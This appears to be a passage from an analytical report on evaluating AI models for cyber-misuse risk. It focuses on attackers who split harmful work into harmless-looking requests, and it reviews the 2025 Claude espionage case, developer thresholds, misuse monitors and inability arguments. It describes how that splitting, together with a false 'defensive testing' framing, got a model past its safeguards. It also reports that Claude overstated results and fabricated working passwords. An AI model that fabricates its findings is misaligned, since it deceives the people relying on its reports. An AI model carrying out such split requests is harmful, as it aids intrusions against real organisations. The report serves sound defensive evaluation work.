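A ratio or difference in success rates can miss part of what an expert gains from AI, such as speed. If an expert still breaks into 90% of targets but can now attack ten in the time one used to take, the success rate hasn't changed but the harm could be ten times as great. Real attacks suggest that scale matters a great deal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift more broadly, as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, which would include the ability to attack more targets.

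### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code to spy on companies and governments. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators chose the targets and built software that gave Claude separate technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate in isolation. They told Claude the work was defensive security testing. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, moved through networks with stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. The operators approved the important decisions, such as when to start exploiting a weakness and what data to steal.

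Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person spent five to twenty minutes. Even with the longest human time and the shortest model time, the person's share of the total time in each example is about 14%.

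The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and investigated it for ten days, banning accounts as it found them.

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. This is a real example of the assumption about recognising failures. An agent working alone might have kept trying to use the false passwords, while a person could quickly find out that they didn't work. Anthropic regards such false claims as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

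The company could observe only the group's use of Claude. It inferred the model's share of the work from the speed, number and pattern of requests. It couldn't see how much time people spent building the software, planning the campaign or using other tools, so the 80% to 90% figure can't be a share of the whole operation.

Several experts questioned the figure or the evidence behind it. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the campaign as a hybrid under human direction and argued that existing automation could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves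 trivial and was more worried by how much of the coordination the AI had done.

According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let defenders look for the same attackers. The Stack quotes a specialist who found little in the report that anyone could verify. This lack of verifiable detail is a serious weakness, because Anthropic benefits from the impression that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them.

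The exact percentage matters less for judging evaluations. Sceptics call the espionage campaign a human-led operation with heavy automation, which is the kind of attack that an end-to-end test leaves out. The group didn't need a model that could run the whole campaign by itself.

### Cases disclosed in 2026

The November case was unusual. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most of the attackers evidently used the model to prepare, then either carried out the rest of the attack by other means or never got that far.

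The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28) and accounted for about 8% of its variation. The November group scored 100, although it had used 30 attack techniques and several low-risk accounts had used more. The software that linked the techniques into one operation set the group apart.

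This suggests that evaluators shouldn't judge an attacker by technical skill alone, but it doesn't show that unskilled people succeed as often as experts. The score measures how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will work. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they accept that better detection may explain some of this.

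Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, agents carried out or coordinated much of the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One espionage operation, which Anthropic links to a known Russian group, targeted more than 20 organisations. In a criminal case, attackers extracted login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A Chinese-speaking group ran agents continuously to look for flaws in network equipment, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

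Anthropic's own cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Russian operation appears to be the work of an experienced state-linked group. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were computing undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. AI seems mainly to have helped these attackers do faster, and at larger scale, work they could already do at least partly themselves. A lone activist who broke into at least four websites is a better example of someone who achieved what might once have taken a team.

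Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often assisted attacks succeed. The attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos models. Some used access keys stolen from legitimate customers, which made their requests appear to come from those customers. Attackers who hid their activity well enough would not appear in the company's reports.

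## How evaluators can allow for split tasks when judging risk

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before release, when it can't yet see how attackers will use the model. Most leading developers therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed to stronger protections, and use test results to judge whether a model has reached one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body of AI developers, finds that most cyber thresholds describe some version of a model that either significantly helps people with little security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out whole attacks without human help. A skilled team that uses several models for different parts of an intrusion fits neither description. The Forum acknowledges that companies generally don't discuss thresholds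 in their frameworks for highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. The companies also haven't agreed on how much help counts as "significant".

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and the evidence for it

OpenAI defines its Critical level of cyber capability mainly by autonomy. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits, at every level of severity, in many hardened and critical real-world systems, with no human intervention.
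- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI took precautions before it was sure that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level after a few days of testing. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. The early precautions were sensible, because a developer that waits for proof leaves a possibly dangerous model poorly protected while the tests run.

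The most direct evidence for the first condition came from tests on real software. OpenAI told Astra to find unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, and to use them to compromise each target. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The supervising experts could not steer the research. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

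Another internal test had 22 targets modelled on software OpenAI uses in its own systems, such as programs that read files or control outgoing network traffic. Astra broke into 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days.

Whether this amounts to "many" hardened systems is a matter of judgement. The expert tests covered only two products, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But Irregular's top class, Elite, had only seven challenges, according to OpenAI. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time ((2/3)^7), so the failures are weak evidence that Astra can't attack such targets. OpenAI was probably right to choose the more cautious rating. AISI's later results on Zero Energy, its hardened simulated network, also support that choice.

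Both conditions describe what the model can do by itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". A rating below Critical therefore gives little reassurance about attacks in which a person directs the model.

OpenAI's analysis of how people might misuse Astra is broader than the threshold. Because a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, OpenAI assesses risk for a whole operation or campaign. It considers three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance. For each one, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. OpenAI uses this analysis to design its safeguards, but it would be just as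 useful for deciding whether a model needs them.

### How the other developers' criteria differ

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its cyber threshold by the harm that a model's help could cause, so a model can reach the threshold without acting alone. The table compares it with OpenAI's and two others that the Forum listed in February 2026.

| Developer | What reaches the threshold | Must the model act alone? | Compared with |
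|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or complete new attacks on hardened targets | Yes | No stated baseline |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Material help that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | No | Other publicly available research and tools |
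| Meta (two of its three) | Automated compromise of a well-protected company network, or automated zero-day attacks on current popular software before defenders can patch it | Yes | No stated baseline |

Google DeepMind's threshold covers split tasks better than OpenAI's, because help with one part of an attack counts if it adds enough expected harm. But it is much harder to test, because "sufficient uplift" and "severe scale" are not defined numerically, and two careful evaluators could disagree about the same results. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

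Once a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model externally. At this stage it also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It therefore uses one baseline to judge how dangerous the model is and another to judge how much risk its release would add.

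Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for cyber offence. The version that took effect in July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The Forum had listed a cyber criterion for Anthropic in February, shortly before the company rewrote the policy: the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks.

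Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyber offence, but the company covers the subject in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, a document of the kind that California law requires from leading developers. It also limits direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that cyber had no chapter or formal rating in the company's August risk report, even though it was the biggest reason for changes in the report. The lack of a threshold in the main policy makes it harder for outsiders to predict which test result would lead Anthropic to strengthen its protections.

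These criteria do not specify how to measure the risk from split tasks. There are four published approaches, and each covers something the others miss.

### Treating unguarded ability as the worst case

Splitting a task can get an attacker past refusals and filters, but it can't give the model skills it doesn't have. For any particular attacker, a model with safeguards should therefore be no more useful than the same model without them. If even the model without safeguards would give the attacker little help, evaluators don't need to know how well the safeguards handle split requests.

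This holds only if the attacker in the test can work the way a real one would. A fully autonomous run isn't the worst case, even with every filter off, because a person might divide the work, check each part and bring in another model. OpenAI notes that in most vulnerability research with agents, a person directs the work, contributes expert knowledge and stops the agent from following dead ends. It excluded such help from its browser and operating-system tests to measure autonomy. Astra working with the same experts might have succeeded sooner or on harder targets.

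Evaluators can allow for split tasks by also letting skilled people use the model without its safeguards however they like, including on separate parts of the task. Such tests are expensive, and few people have the skills for them. A cheaper substitute is to give the model the parts one at a time and score each, though this leaves out whatever a skilled person would add.

Even a well-designed worst case gives no credit for safeguards, so it can't show whether a product is safe to release.

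### Finding the bottlenecks in an attack

Google DeepMind proposed a framework in 2025 for studying an attack stage by stage to find where AI would remove a bottleneck. In the general method, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, evaluators choose a realistic attacker and target, list the steps the attacker must complete, and identify the hardest or most expensive ones. They then test whether a model makes those steps easier.

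Suppose an attack takes 400 hours of skilled work: 200 to find a vulnerability, 150 to write the exploit and 50 for other work. (These numbers are invented.) A model that does 90% of the other work saves 45 hours, or 11% of the total. A model that does 90% of the search for a vulnerability saves 180 hours, or 45%. Neither can carry out the attack alone, so both would score zero on an end-to-end test, although the second saves four times as many hours.

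In this example, once the search takes only 20 hours, writing the exploit becomes the bottleneck, taking 150 of the remaining 220 hours. The next model could then make a large difference by improving at that step, even if its average score across all the stages barely changed.

The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to draw up the list of stages, usually based on past attacks by people. An AI system may find a different route, or use a method that was too slow to be worthwhile for people. A model that helps slightly at every stage could also let attackers run many more operations, even if it removes no single bottleneck.

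The Forum proposes updating the analysis as developers learn from incidents and new tests. This helps, but an analysis updated this way will lag behind attackers who do something new. End-to-end tests are a useful check because an agent free to choose its own route may find one that the evaluators left out.

### Comparing with the best open model

Misuse uplift depends on the baseline, so evaluators need to know how far an attacker could get with the best open-weight model alone, which anyone can download and run privately. They then test the open-weight model together with the guarded model.

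In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

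In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the leading models could reliably do was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months means they can do tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7) and 2^(7/4.7)). This advantage is real, but much smaller than a comparison with no AI at all would suggest.

Attackers also care about price. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker might use GLM-5.2, the open model, wherever it is good enough and save Opus 4.6, the closed one, for the hardest steps.

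AISI's estimate needs regular updating. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them, and newer ones such as GLM-5.3 are now available. But AISI cautions that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the time lag stayed the same, open models would have caught up with those two between August and November. A joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading US closed models.

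Testing every combination of models quickly becomes impractical, since three models can be assigned to six stages in 729 ways (3^6). Evaluators can instead test each model on each stage, which takes 18 sets of tests, then run only the most promising combinations in full. They still need the full runs because information can get lost when one model takes over from another.

A more fundamental objection is that this baseline rises with every release. If each developer shows only that its model adds little to what is already available, all of them can justify releasing more dangerous models, and the total risk keeps growing. Ratings on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks depend heavily on the baseline. IT Brief New Zealand reports that helping someone find the Log4Shell vulnerability before its public disclosure would have counted as a major gain for attackers, but helping them find it now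 counts as no gain because scanners and existing models can already do so.

The solution is to report both the model's total ability and the risk it adds. Total ability determines how urgently defenders need to prepare, while the added risk is more relevant to whether a company should release a particular model. Anthropic has a similar rule for the threats its policy does cover. It commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if other developers' models pose them too. When a comparison with those models plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. The same rule would make sense for cyber offence.

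### Testing safeguards on sequences of requests

The other three approaches estimate how much damage a model could help cause. Developers also need to know how much of that damage the safeguards would prevent when an attacker splits the work across many requests.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors, which are separate AI systems that read an agent's conversation and flag misuse. The test includes 582 conversations in which a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests, and 583 benign conversations. The table shows results for one model, Gemma 4, used as the monitor in four ways, with false alarms on at most 10% of benign conversations.

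| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without the earlier conversation | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages extracted from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

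Seeing the whole conversation raised detection by about 16 to 17 points. The monitor with no memory still caught more than three-quarters of the attacks, probably because it judged what the agent did. Harmless-looking requests can still lead an agent to do something visibly harmful.

The last column counts a flag only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieved the final goal. Nearly all the mistimed flags were too early. This may be less of a problem than it appears from the low percentages, since an early flag can still stop an attack. But a monitor that reacts to preparation is more likely to interrupt people doing similar work for good reasons.

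On most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed. But a refused request could give a developer looking for attackers across several conversations a useful warning about the user.

These detection rates are probably higher than they would be against real attackers. Each attack took place within one conversation, a single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and nobody adapted the attacks to evade the monitors. In DecompBench, by contrast, a monitor that could read only the current conversation would have seen just one part of the split task. Giving a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent hid a side task across several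 code changes, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

OpenAI describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model that blocks high-risk answers. It also links separate conversations by account, so repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale can lead to an account review, tighter restrictions or a ban. OpenAI monitors high-risk users more broadly, but it presumably would not extend that monitoring to an attacker's new account until the account's behaviour raised suspicion.

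### False alarms, privacy and multiple accounts

A 10% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in practice because most users aren't attackers. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is part of an attack, and a monitor catches 95.6% of these. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag about 96 and wrongly flag about 9,990, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Security professionals would be affected most, since their work looks so much like an attack. If each of their conversations had a 10% chance of a false alarm, someone with 20 conversations would have an 88% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9^20).

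In OpenAI's own tests, strict safeguards blocked much legitimate work. On a set of defensive tasks that required a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders. On authorised attack exercises, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI says it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. Approved access removes most of this friction for people who have it, but others have to wait or use another model. Approved accounts are also more valuable to steal, so individual members must turn on extra account security.

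Connecting conversations also reduces privacy, because the developer has to keep some record of what each user did. Some business customers pay for services on the understanding that the developer won't keep their data. A related system at OpenAI shows the conflict between privacy and monitoring. It monitors for agents that exceed their instructions, but certain API requests lack a lasting conversation identifier, so it can't link them into one record or pause those conversations automatically. A developer could reduce the intrusion by storing risk scores instead of full conversations, but reviewers would then find it harder to tell a mistake from an attack.

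Monitoring is weakest against an attacker who uses several accounts or providers. A company may be able to connect accounts that behave alike, but it can't monitor a rival's service or an open model on the attacker's own computer. Companies could share warnings about suspicious users, but this would further reduce privacy, and one company's false alarm could lock an innocent person out of several services.

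Monitoring across requests is still worthwhile. An attacker who has to spread the work over many accounts needs more time and money, and has to combine the results without help from a model that has the whole plan in its context. Developers could also limit the false alarms by focusing on steps that are both bottlenecks in an attack and too hard for open models. Blocking a step that an open model can do achieves little, because the attacker can switch to that model.

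### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

A developer whose model is weak enough may not need to show that its safeguards work. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. This "inability" argument is meant to form part of a safety case. To be convincing, an argument of this kind has to establish three things:

- Causing serious harm with the model would require it to have certain abilities.
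- The tests cover those abilities.
- The model fails the tests even when evaluators try hard to get its best performance.

Split tasks undermine the first claim, because the attacker no longer needs one model with all the abilities. Suppose an attack has two difficult parts. Model A succeeds at the first part 90% of the time and never at the second, while model B succeeds at the second 90% of the time and never at the first. Each model would fail every end-to-end test, so each developer would have excellent evidence for an inability argument. An attacker using both models would succeed 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

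The developer has to argue instead that the model's misuse uplift is close to zero, which requires much more evidence. Evaluators have to test the parts of a task as well as the whole, include people who can direct the model, and combine the model with the best alternatives. For example, the score of zero for DecompBench's small unguarded model wouldn't be enough evidence, because that model received only whole tasks.

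The argument can also become outdated when someone builds a better scaffold or releases a model with the missing ability. A developer can then strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on an open model it has already released, so an argument for releasing an open model needs a larger margin of safety.

Inability arguments are no longer plausible for the strongest models. OpenAI's rating of Astra rules out an inability argument for that model, so the company has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Inability arguments are still useful for smaller models if they cover assisted and split attacks.

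### What an evaluation report should state

OpenAI's account of its browser test is a fairly good example of reporting. The company states what Astra received, how long the work took, what the supervisors were allowed to do and that the first build lacked some defences. It withholds the product names and exploit details because some systems may still be unpatched. Evaluators can explain a test's conditions in this way without publishing instructions for an attack.

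A report that informs decisions about misuse should give these facts:

- **The system:** the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, the scaffold and tools, and the number of agents working together.
- **The starting point:** the instructions, source code, vulnerability descriptions, passwords and network access that the agent received.
- **The target:** which defences were on, whether anyone was watching for intruders, and whether the evaluators knew that the task was possible.
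- **The safeguards:** which filters and refusals were active, what kind of account the tester used, and how many attempts the safeguards stopped.
- **The human role:** whether people only supervised or also planned, checked results and completed steps, along with their skills and the hours they spent.
- **The budget and the runs:** the limits on time and tokens, how often the agent reached them, the number of attempts, and both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once.
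- **Possible distortions:** whether solutions were public before the model's training ended, whether the agent had internet access, and how the evaluators checked for cheating.
- **The parts of the task:** the success rate at each stage as well as for the whole attack, and the stage at which failed runs stopped.
- **The baseline:** the best alternative models on the date of the test, their results on the same tasks, and the results of combining them with the tested model.
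- **Split requests:** whether the evaluators tested the safeguards within one conversation, across sessions and across accounts, with the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for each.
- **The decision:** which threshold the developer applied, who made the judgement, how uncertain they were, and what would lead them to test again.
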